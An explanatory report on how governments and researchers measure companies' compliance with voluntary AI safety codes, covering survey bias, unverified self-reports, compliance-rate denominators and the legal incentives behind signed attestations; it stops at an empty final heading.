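# Measuring compliance with voluntary AI codes when companies report on themselves

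## What is a voluntary AI code, and what counts as complying with it?

A voluntary AI code is a published set of practices that a company may sign or adopt without being legally required to. The practices range from testing a model for dangerous abilities before release to telling users when an image is AI-generated. A company that has publicly agreed to follow a code is a signatory. Governments have relied on such codes since 2023, and they learn mostly from self-reports whether signatories comply. A self-report is any statement a company makes about its own compliance, such as a survey answer, a score it gives itself, or a report on its website. Many self-reports are presumably accurate, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones are, and companies have more reason to publish good news than bad.

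The voluntary codes with the most at stake cover frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have some good reasons to start with voluntary measures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment, and that one set of practices can span countries with different laws. They also note that, without a penalty, a company may stay out, claim to take part but change nothing, follow only some of the recommendations, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. A list of signatories reveals only the first of these problems.

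### The main frontier commitments

Four sets of commitments hold most of what frontier AI companies have jointly promised governments.

| Code | Who signed | What signatories promise | Reporting and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Voluntary AI Commitments (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (July 2023); Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI (September 2023); Apple (July 2024) | Eight points, including adversarial testing, protection of model weights and marking of AI-made images and audio | A public report on each significant new model; no outside check of compliance |
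| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 at first: from the US, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI; from Canada, Cohere; from France, Mistral AI; from South Korea, Naver and Samsung Electronics; from the UAE, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute; from China, Zhipu.ai. Others joined later | A published safety framework with risk thresholds, and no release of a model whose risks stay above them | A public account of implementation, with exceptions for sensitive information; no compulsory outside check |
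| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI for one chapter only | Practices on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security | A binding law stands behind it, and an EU regulator can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | The auditor and internal teams report to the board committee; no enforcement mechanism |

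The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) include only a narrow duty to report. For each significant new model in scope, companies agreed to publish their safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They did not agree to publish evidence of compliance with the other seven commitments, except for a description of their testing procedures in the same reports. The commitments have no expiry date, but companies intend them to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. They remained in place after the withdrawal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

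Under the Seoul commitments, each company publishes a safety framework, its rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) stressed the most drastic promise, that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The transparency clauses are less strict. Under the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, companies explain publicly how they carry out the commitments unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in judging the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company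 could keep that promise by saying that nobody outside takes part.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the newest of the four codes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Controls monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. Outside auditing is the main advance over 2023. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since set dates for it, the first on 31 December 2026.

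### How voluntary the codes are

The Joint Commitment is only a pledge. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a mechanism to enforce it. A signatory that never hired an auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps lose some customers, but it would face no penalty under the accord. The 2023 commitments are also pledges without penalties.

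Other codes are optional to join, but a company that falsely claims to have joined one can break the law. US law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has used that rule against firms that falsely claimed to take part in privacy schemes. It is less clear how far the rule covers promises about model safety, since frontier companies make those promises to governments at least as much as to customers. Duball observed that Trump did not include the Federal Trade Commission when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

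The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) presents the EU Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models bind every provider in the European market, signatory or not. A company that declines the Code must show in some other way that it meets the Act. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, because it signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, so the US administration overstated the matter when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so, but signing was still less voluntary than making a pledge at a White House ceremony.

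The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the law behind the Code on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and levy fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the Commission's release. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

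These differences affect how useful a self-report is. A company that can lose money over a false statement has a reason to check it first, but also a reason to word it vaguely, so a legal threat does not necessarily make the report more informative.

### Four levels of compliance

Compliance with a voluntary AI code can be judged at four levels: whether the company has a policy on paper, whether it has put the policy into practice, whether the practice works reliably over time, and whether it achieves the outcome the code was for. A company can pass at one level and fail at the next, and the evidence gets harder to obtain at each step.

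One example is the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. The files that contain the weights are, for practical purposes, the trained model. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot retrieve the copy. The 2023 signatories promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it, to run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats (theft or sabotage by a company's own people), and to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

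A company needs only a document to show that a policy exists, though a useful one is dated, names who is responsible and is specific enough that someone could violate it. Outsiders can often gather this evidence themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identifies model weight security as a common element.

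Checking whether a company follows its policy in practice requires evidence from inside the company. An examiner would want to compare the list of accounts that can read the weight files with the jobs of the people who hold them, and to see the staffing of the insider-threat team and the settings of the storage system. If 40 people need the weights for their work and 300 accounts can open them, the company is not following its policy, even if the policy is excellent.

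The public usually has only the company's own description in place of such evidence. Wang and colleagues split the weight-security promise into three yes-or-no indicators (cybersecurity practices, an insider-threat programme and restricted access) and gave a point only where a company's public documents showed that it met the indicator. Of the 16 signatories, 11 received no points. Wang and colleagues warn that a company may comply without publishing anything, because no company promised to publish on this subject and security details can help a thief. A zero means that outsiders cannot confirm compliance. It is weak evidence of a breach, and would be stronger only if companies with good security usually disclosed it.

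Checking that security controls work reliably requires records covering months: logs of who opened the files, the dates on which departing staff lost their access, the alerts that monitoring raised and how staff responded, and the results of staged thefts. A one-day visit is a poor substitute. Suppose an access control fails for one week in a year. An inspector who arrives on a random day has about a 2% chance of finding it off (7 days in 365), while one who pulls the logs for 25 random days has about a 39% chance. A thief inside the company can wait for that week. The Joint Commitment, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has the external auditor assess whether controls "are operating as intended". Either a one-day visit or a review of a year of logs would fit that wording, so much of what the audits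 can reveal will depend on which one the companies commission.

The intended outcome is that no unauthorised person obtains the weights. Evidence for it would include forensic searches for signs of copying, intelligence about what rivals and foreign states hold, and monitoring for the files online. A clean record is only mildly reassuring, because a theft may have gone unnoticed or nobody competent may have tried. A theft doesn't prove a breach of the promise either, because the 2023 text refers to reducing "the risk of unsanctioned release", and a company can reduce that risk and still have its weights stolen.

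### Compliance and adequacy

A company can also do everything it promised without reducing the danger. A compliance review checks whether a company did what its code or framework requires, while an adequacy review checks whether following the code or framework would control the risk. The Seoul text mentions outsiders' role in assessing the "adequacy" of a company's safety framework separately from their role in assessing adherence to it.

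One company might promise that two people will approve every use of its model weights and manage this 95% of the time, while another promises appropriate security and protects its weights with only a password. A strict compliance review would fail the first company and might well pass the second, even though the second company's weights would be much easier to steal. Vague promises cause this problem throughout the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues found that the text gave no decidable criteria for whether a company had done enough, so they had to build their own from its phrases. For example, hardly any large technology company could fail the eighth point, which is to support research on society's greatest challenges.

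The problem is worse where companies write their own rules. Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory drafts its own framework, chooses its own thresholds with whatever outside input it thinks appropriate, and may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. It can therefore improve its compliance rate by promising less. The commitments include a partial safeguard, a note that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out thresholds so vague that no one could tell whether they had been crossed. Companies have less control over whether the EU Code is adequate, because 13 independent experts drafted it and the Commission then confirmed it as a means of meeting the Act. An examiner can therefore concentrate on whether a company follows the Code, though it is still fair to ask the Commission whether the Code is good enough.

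### The denominator

People who quote a compliance rate often leave out the denominator. Suppose that 50 companies develop general-purpose models, 20 of them have signed a code, and a ministry writes to those 20. Ten answer, and nine of the ten report that they comply. Even if every answer is true, the resulting 90% rate describes only the companies that answered. Among signatories, the rate could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the ten that didn't answer comply, to 95%, if all of them do. Among all 50 companies, the survey shows little more than that at least 18% comply.

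The compliance rate for the Seoul commitments depends on which companies are counted. METR counts 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, and the commitments began with 16 signatories. Nvidia is on METR's list but was not among the 16, so by this count at most 11 of the original signatories, or 69%, have published policies, not three quarters. The number of signatories also grew. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit at which the frameworks were due. A company that already has a framework when it joins raises the rate without any change in what the first 16 did.

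Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the EU Code in August 2025, whereas the European Commission's list, in a copy stored in September 2026, has 21 companies plus xAI. Another EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and a compliance rate for one code is not evidence about the other. The company that signed the Joint Commitment as xAI appears as SpaceX in December's coverage of the same accord, so merging the two lists would count it twice and give a total of seven signatories.

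A compliance rate among signatories also doesn't reflect the conduct of companies that never signed. Besides Meta, the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as absent from the EU Code. But counting non-signatories as failures would be a mistake, because Meta has a published frontier framework on METR's list and so meets at least the paper level of a commitment like the one it declined in the EU Code. A simple count also gives Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, the same weight as Google, although a lapse at Google would matter to far more people.

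Some signatories have little to comply with. Several companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 mostly do not develop models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a promise about protecting model weights suits them. Counting such a company as failing lowers the average score, but excluding it means deciding case by case which companies the promise applies to.

Counting models raises the same problem. The July 2023 White House commitments covered only models more powerful than anything the industry had then released, so a company behind the leaders might never have had a model in scope. The September version covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, which includes every signatory's next flagship but still leaves out its smaller releases. A company that launches one flagship and ten smaller models in a year needs to publish only one report to comply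 in full.

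## What do surveys and companies' own reports measure?

The easiest way to find out whether companies follow a voluntary code is to ask them. A regulator can send every company the same questions and publish the share that answer yes, or ask each company to write a public report in a set format. Both methods measure what someone at the company was willing and able to say.

### From a list of companies to a published rate

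A survey starts with a population, the companies the regulator wants to describe, and a sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor can draw them. If a code has 20 signatories, the frame is the list of signatories. Nobody has a complete list of businesses that use AI, so for a code meant for all of them the surveyor uses a business register or a commercial panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. The surveyor then decides whom to ask at each company, writes the questions, collects the answers, converts them into scores and averages the scores.

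Australia's Responsible AI Index, for example, scores organisations on the AI practices they report. The research firm Fifth Quadrant produces it, and the government's National AI Centre sponsors it. *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) covered organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. Fifth Quadrant found respondents through an online business panel and kept only people who ran or strongly influenced their organisation's AI strategy. In April and early May 2025, 418 of them completed a 15-minute questionnaire about 45 practices, such as setting up an AI risk committee. An organisation earned two points for each practice its respondent said it had implemented, one for each it planned and none otherwise. With five groups of practices weighted equally, the average score was 43 out of 100.

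Under this scoring rule, an organisation that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50. Fifth Quadrant would place it in the second-highest of its four groups, called "Implementing".

Sampling error is a smaller worry. In a random sample of 418, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about five points. But a panel is not a random sample, and surveying more people from the same panel would not correct for the companies missing from it.

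### Four ways the answers go wrong

Companies that do badly have more reason to ignore a survey. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies comply with a code, and that half of these reply, but only a fifth of the other 40 do. The regulator receives 38 replies, 30 of them from companies that comply, and publishes a compliance rate of 79%, even though every reply is truthful. Doubling both response rates would leave the 79% unchanged, because the error depends on the ratio between them. When there are only a few companies to ask, as in the survey behind the AI Safety Index, which grades frontier AI companies, a single refusal can change the result a lot.

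The response rate also depends on who asks. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to limit deceptive AI content in elections. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% of them gave some information to Mark Warner, who then chaired the US Senate Intelligence Committee. When the Brennan Center, a policy institute with no power over the companies, wrote to all 27 in December 2024, 12 answered. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Warner wrote before the US election and the Brennan Center wrote after it.

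Respondents also want to look good, both to the regulator and to themselves. Anonymity removes the first motive for an individual company, but an industry that hopes to avoid legislation still gains if its members all give flattering answers. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* provides some indirect evidence, from nearly 250 users of an online tool that lets organisations assess themselves and receive a tailored report. The users scored 44 on their reported practices, almost the same as the 2025 panel. Yet they rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, compared with the panel's 7.4, perhaps because people who want a diagnosis have less reason to flatter themselves. The comparison is only suggestive, because the panel answered a differently worded question, about designing and building responsible AI, and the tool's users chose to take part.

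Some respondents don't know their company's AI practices. Chief information or technology officers made up 20% of the 2025 panel and general managers or directors 18%, while heads of AI governance, risk or ethics made up 5%. About two-thirds of the organisations used AI systems from outside vendors, and only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance. A manager who vouches for the fairness of a purchased system without such an assessment is mostly repeating what the vendor said. Respondents can also lower a company's score by not knowing about a practice it has.

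Finally, companies can interpret a vague question differently. In the same survey, 94% of organisations reported having AI standards or guidelines in place. So did 81% of the lowest-scoring group, which had implemented an average of only four or five of the 45 practices. These answers can all be true if "in place" includes a document that nobody applies. A better question would specify the action, the period and the systems: "Of the AI systems you introduced last year, which were tested for bias before launch by someone outside the development team?"

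Regulators have three common remedies, and none of them works on every kind of error.

| Source of error | Anonymity | Specific questions | Requests for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak performers don't reply | Helps if they fear exposure, but the regulator can't tell whom to chase | Little effect, though a long questionnaire puts people off | Probably makes it worse, because weak performers have the least to send |
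| Wish to look good | Helps most here | Help, because a false answer has to be more deliberate | Help a lot, because a bluff now needs a document |
| Respondent doesn't know | No help | Help if "don't know" is an option and a colleague can answer | Help, because someone has to find the record |
| Vague question | No help | Remove most of the problem | Help, because the document reveals how the company read the question |

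Companies can't easily provide evidence anonymously, because their internal logs and policies usually identify them. One solution is for a statistics office to collect these records and pass only totals to the regulator.

### Broad claims and specific practices in Australia

The best-known result from the Australian index is the gap between what organisations believe about their use of AI and what they do. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) reports a survey of 413 executives. Their average agreement with eight statements, such as that their organisation's AI systems "are designed to be safe", was 78%. On average, 29% of organisations had implemented each of eight example practices, one for each statement, chosen from the 38 practices in that year's survey. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, reported that an earlier edition found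 a similar gap, with 82% of businesses believing they practised responsible AI and fewer than 24% having concrete measures in place.

The latest edition, from 2025, includes the same eight statements and eight practices. Averaged in the same way, agreement with the statements was about 80% and use of the practices was about 29%, so the gap had not closed. For example, 84% of organisations agreed that their systems were designed to be safe and not to harm or deceive people, but only 33% had carried out safety risk assessments.

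Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) highlights a different comparison. It compares the share of respondents who rated their organisation's performance at eight or more out of ten on the guardrails of Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the code then in force, with the share that had implemented related practices. The gap was widest on human oversight, where 58% gave a rating of eight or more and 23% had implemented specific oversight and control measures.

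The size of these gaps depends heavily on which practice is compared with which belief. The 23% refers to measures designed for AI systems that learn or act autonomously, while 37% had mechanisms that let a person intervene in critical AI decisions, which is closer to what the 58% were confident about. Using the 37% figure would cut the gap from 35 points to 21. On record-keeping, 52% were highly confident that they kept structured records to demonstrate compliance, and Fifth Quadrant compared this with the 49% that had documented how they developed their AI. Only 32% had kept structured records of AI use, and using that figure would widen the gap from three points to 20.

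Both sides of every comparison are also self-reports, made by the same person in the same 15 minutes. The index therefore shows that people claim much more when a question is general than when it is specific, but not whether the 29% is right. A gap also doesn't prove that the general claim is false, because a company may run a simple AI system safely without the specific practice, and 16% of the organisations in the survey were still introducing AI. Still, a regulator that publishes an adherence rate based on general questions should expect it to be far higher than one based on specific questions.

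### Public reports under the Hiroshima Process

A public report lets a company explain itself to anyone who reads it. The largest public reporting scheme for AI developers comes from the Hiroshima Process. The G7 countries began this process in 2023, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the reporting scheme for the code, which launched in February 2025.

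The OECD collects and publishes the reports but does not check whether they are true. Under the rules in the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Companies attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD may remove a company from its list if the company's conduct turns out not to match its report, but without checks it would have to hear of the mismatch from somebody else.

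*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many of the 39 questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to answer in general terms. For instance, they typically wrote that they had policies on privacy but said little about how they kept personal details out of training data. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were piloting. They described adversarial testing but rarely gave error rates or other results. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and one focused on the company's models, so readers often couldn't compare them.

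Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some large developers gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own published documents instead, even though large developers face the closest public scrutiny and have the most staff to write reports. Linking may save work for a company that already publishes a lot, but readers then have to find the answer themselves, and the linked page may change later.

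The OECD revised the framework in 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so a reader can see whether a company that ticks a box can also describe what it does. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, drew on 31 reports submitted between June and September. When the new version launched in May, IT-Online reported that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it, so at most about 60% of them had reported by September. The OECD will include the rest in its next analysis if they report by 15 January 2027.

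More specific questions have produced more informative answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, 16 described how their risk management covered agents over a system's lifetime, and eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent could reach. From the first figure alone, a reader might conclude that 77% of these companies manage the risks of agents well, but only 31% described an assessment that thorough. A company may do more than it wrote down, and companies that volunteer to report are probably more careful than those that don't.

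### Were the reports complete, and were they true?

Researchers have most closely examined the self-reports that companies filed under the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation. Its 2022 version contained 44 commitments and 128 measures, and the large online platforms that signed it promised to report every six months using a common template.

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) reviews the first reports under that version, 859 pages from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter. Two people independently graded each section, and the lead authors resolved disagreements. Descriptions were incomplete or missing for 55% of the measures that called for them, and at least some data was missing for 64% of the measures that called for figures. Twitter, which left the code a few months later, failed on every measure, but the shares were still 49% and 58% without it.

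Some answers were long but irrelevant. When asked how it improved users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. Other answers contained numbers that meant little. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly active users, while Meta estimated around 5% for its own platforms, roughly 750 times as high. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausible but did not investigate it. Different definitions of a fake account might explain part of the difference, but readers can't tell from the two reports.

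Platforms scored best on political advertising because Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of the measures in that section. The three companies wrote that they banned political advertising, and the graders could accept that as a reason not to answer, although earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement of its ban insufficient. A company could therefore raise its compliance rate with an unchecked claim that reduced the number of measures it was scored on.

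Mündges and Park measured how complete the reports were, which they distinguished from whether the reports were true. A company could therefore get full marks for a detailed but false report, or the lowest mark despite doing everything it had promised. They also found several claims that published evidence cast doubt on or contradicted. The EFCSN (2024), a network of more than 50 European fact-checking organisations, went further and concluded that some platforms were misrepresenting their current policies in their reports. Its members are well placed to notice this, but some also receive money from platforms and want the code to guarantee that funding.

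Researchers can test a company's report without access to the company by asking the partners it names. *Accountability in name only* (Botan, 2026) compared reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok with a February 2025 survey of 41 fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. The survey covered 50 agreements with platforms, 36 of them with Facebook or Instagram. This confirmed that the partnerships in Meta's reports existed, and fact-checkers generally rated them good or fair. They rated TikTok's poor or very poor, though the survey included only four. The most common complaint was that fact-checkers couldn't find out what happened to their work. Platforms reported that they labelled or demoted false posts, but one respondent wrote of the platforms' data that "we can't verify that it is accurate". Partners can confirm that an agreement exists and say whether the platform responds to them, but only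 the platform knows how far it demoted a post.

Botan's grid for assessing the reports would also suit AI codes. For each commitment, an assessor separately judges whether the company described what it does, whether it supplied figures, and whether the assessor could verify those figures from independent or public sources. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) brought in 14 national and regional hubs so that people with local knowledge could judge what platforms had done in each country. Botan rated Google, Meta and Microsoft low and TikTok partial on giving fact-checkers access to data.

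In 2025 the code became part of the enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok considerably scaled back their commitments as this happened. Their later reports may look more complete because they have less to cover.

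### Scoring companies on their word

The Brennan Center's review of the AI Elections Accord scored the 27 signatories on their own statements, which it took as given. It used what they had written to Warner, on the accord's website and in reply to the center's own request. For each of the accord's eight commitments, it rated whether a company had met the commitment, had partly met it, or had reported nothing or made no progress. It excused companies from commitments that did not fit their business, such as content policies for Arm, which designs chips. A company's score for each commitment was its best rating from any of the three sources. When companies reported, they addressed 66.4% of the commitments on average.

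These scores measure disclosure, so a high score means that a company made specific claims about most of its promises. Because the Brennan Center kept the best of three ratings, a company that answered every request had three chances to score well. Only six companies answered every request, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This gives companies with large policy staffs an advantage that has little to do with elections. As with the zeros in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, the lowest rating may mean only that a company didn't write about its work. But silence counts against a company more here, because the accord's signatories promised to be transparent with the public.

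A score of this kind is most useful for deciding what to check next. Google reported a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, and a journalist could ask the fund whether the money arrived. But X, formerly Twitter, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, which nobody could prove wrong. Companies that make checkable claims risk being proved wrong, and they deserve some credit for that even before anyone checks.

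### Why regulators should still ask

Self-reports take very little time. The 418 respondents to the Australian survey spent just over 100 hours on it in total, and it covered eight industry groups and organisations of all sizes from 20 employees up. No regulator could inspect that many companies in five weeks.

Surveys and companies' own reports are fairly believable when the news is bad. Companies have little reason to invent a failing, so if only 23% of organisations report special oversight for autonomous systems, the true share is probably not much higher, except where respondents didn't know about their organisation's oversight. Favourable figures need adjusting downwards, and the size of the adjustment has to come from checks, such as the inspections of US defence contractors that had scored their own cybersecurity. A regulator that knows how often reports are wrong can then use a formula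 to correct the overall rate.

Repeated surveys can reveal trends even when each one is biased. If companies overstate their compliance by 20 points every year, a rise of 10 points is still a real rise. This works only while the questions and the incentives stay the same. Fifth Quadrant raised the number of practices in its index from 38 to 45 in 2025, and that October the National AI Centre replaced the ten guardrails with six new practices, so the safest comparison is between questions that did not change. Similar averages can also hide large differences between samples. Fifth Quadrant took the near-identical scores of its panel (43) and its tool's users (44) as a sign that 44 was a fair reading of the national picture. But 31% of the tool's users were in the lowest group, compared with 17% of the panel, and 21% were in the highest, compared with 12% of the panel.

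Answering questions can also prompt a company to examine its own practices. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a Hiroshima report could help an organisation clarify who was responsible for what, find gaps and consolidate scattered policies. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also notes that participants reported several internal benefits. This evidence again comes from self-reports by companies that chose to take part, but the claim is plausible and companies gain little by exaggerating it. Among users of the Australian tool, 20% had robust processes for noticing when a live AI system drifted or caused unintended harm, and 34% planned to introduce monitoring for drift. If Fifth Quadrant surveyed the same organisations again in a year, it could find out how many said they had done so.

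## Does a signed attestation make a company's report more accurate?

An attestation is a self-report that a named, responsible person signs. The signer or the company may be liable if it is false, whereas a manager who exaggerates in an anonymous survey faces no such risk. This liability should make attestations more accurate, but how much depends mainly on how likely someone is to discover a false one.

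In 2024, for example, the US government introduced a secure software attestation form for companies that sell it software. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that the company consistently followed certain practices, such as using automated tools to look for vulnerabilities, when developing particular products. The form carried a date and a warning that a wilfully false answer could be a crime.

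Each of these features deals with a different weakness of surveys. An executive whose name is on the form has a reason to ask the engineers before signing, while a survey respondent might guess. A defined claim leaves less room for generous interpretation. A date lets an inspector check the claim against the records. Without one, a company that says it "tests its models" can explain gaps in last year's logs by saying it has improved since. The possible penalty discourages flattering answers. None of this helps with companies that don't answer, and the penalty gives weak performers another reason not to.

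Some attestations have few of these features. The one that accompanies a Hiroshima Process report, for example, covers pages of free text and carries no fine.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a company gains B by claiming to comply when it does not. The gain might be a contract, money saved by skipping work, or more lenient treatment from a regulator. If the chance of being caught is p and the penalty is F, a false claim costs the company p × F on average. Overstating therefore brings a net gain on average when B is greater than p × F, or equivalently when p is less than B ÷ F.

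If a company can gain $1 million by overstating its compliance, and would be fined $4.6 million if caught, the chance of detection has to be above about 22% (1 ÷ 4.6) before honesty pays better on average. The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025 to settle allegations that included a false cybersecurity score. At a 10% chance of detection, the average penalty is only $460,000, so the company gains an average of $540,000 by overstating. Deterring it at that detection rate would take a penalty of more than $10 million.

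A regulator can also reduce B, the difference between what a company gets by lying and what it gets by telling the truth. Under the software scheme, a vendor that couldn't attest to a practice could submit a plan for adopting it, and the agency could seek permission to keep using the product in the meantime. If that option reduced B to $300,000, a detection rate of 7% would be enough.

Suppose the executive who signs a false report would earn an extra $20,000 if the company won the contract but lose $300,000 in pay if the lie came out. The executive should refuse to sign if the chance of detection is above 7%, even though the company would gain from the lie at any chance up to 22%. This difference is the main reason to have a named signer. A named signer helps less if the company can find someone more willing to sign, or if the signer relies on assurances from subordinates and never learns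 the truth.

Companies also make false claims through carelessness. A company that thinks there is a 20% chance that its statement is wrong, and a 10% chance that anyone would notice if it were, faces an expected penalty of $92,000 (20% of 10% of $4.6 million). It should be willing to spend up to that amount to check the statement. Encouraging these checks may help regulators more than deterring lies does, since most executives probably don't set out to lie.

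### How the law reaches a voluntary statement

Three US laws matter most when an AI company makes a false voluntary statement, and they differ in the size of the penalty and the chance of detection.

A company can break the rule against deceiving customers, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, without signing anything. A blog post or privacy policy can break it if it is likely to mislead customers about something that affects their choices. After a first deception, the FTC usually obtains only an order to stop. If the company breaks that order, the FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation. For a first false claim, then, the F in the model is mostly legal fees and bad publicity.

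The False Claims Act is much harsher, but it covers only claims on government money. A company that knowingly makes a false claim owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each claim, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If the government's loss equals the company's gain, triple damages alone lower the detection rate needed for deterrence to about a third. The law also gives insiders a financial reason to come forward, since a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, or $690,000 to $1.38 million of a $4.6 million settlement.

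Rewards like these can matter more than the size of the penalty. If ten employees know that an attestation is false, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 26%, above the 22% threshold. With five employees, it is 14%. But a pledge at a White House ceremony involves no payment, so the False Claims Act would apply only if a company repeated the promise to win or keep federal money.

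California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their own safety frameworks. A literally true statement can still be misleading. Both prohibitions exempt a statement that the company made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A company that never checked its own practices would have trouble meeting the second condition.

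California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The penalties also cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that ignores its own rules and then reports that it followed them risks two violations. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If a company stands to gain $1 million from a violation, a single $10 million penalty would outweigh the gain at any detection rate above 10%, but a $1 million penalty can't outweigh it even if detection is certain. Releasing a flagship model a month early is probably worth far more than $1 million to a frontier company, so any deterrent has to come mostly from embarrassment, lost customers and lawsuits.

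The law makes detection somewhat more likely by forbidding retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requiring large developers to set up anonymous reporting channels. But it offers whistleblowers no share of the penalty, and according to the Assembly's analysis, the amendments removed contractors from the protections. Contractors may see a company's testing from the inside while depending less on the company for their careers.

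### The rise and fall of the secure software form

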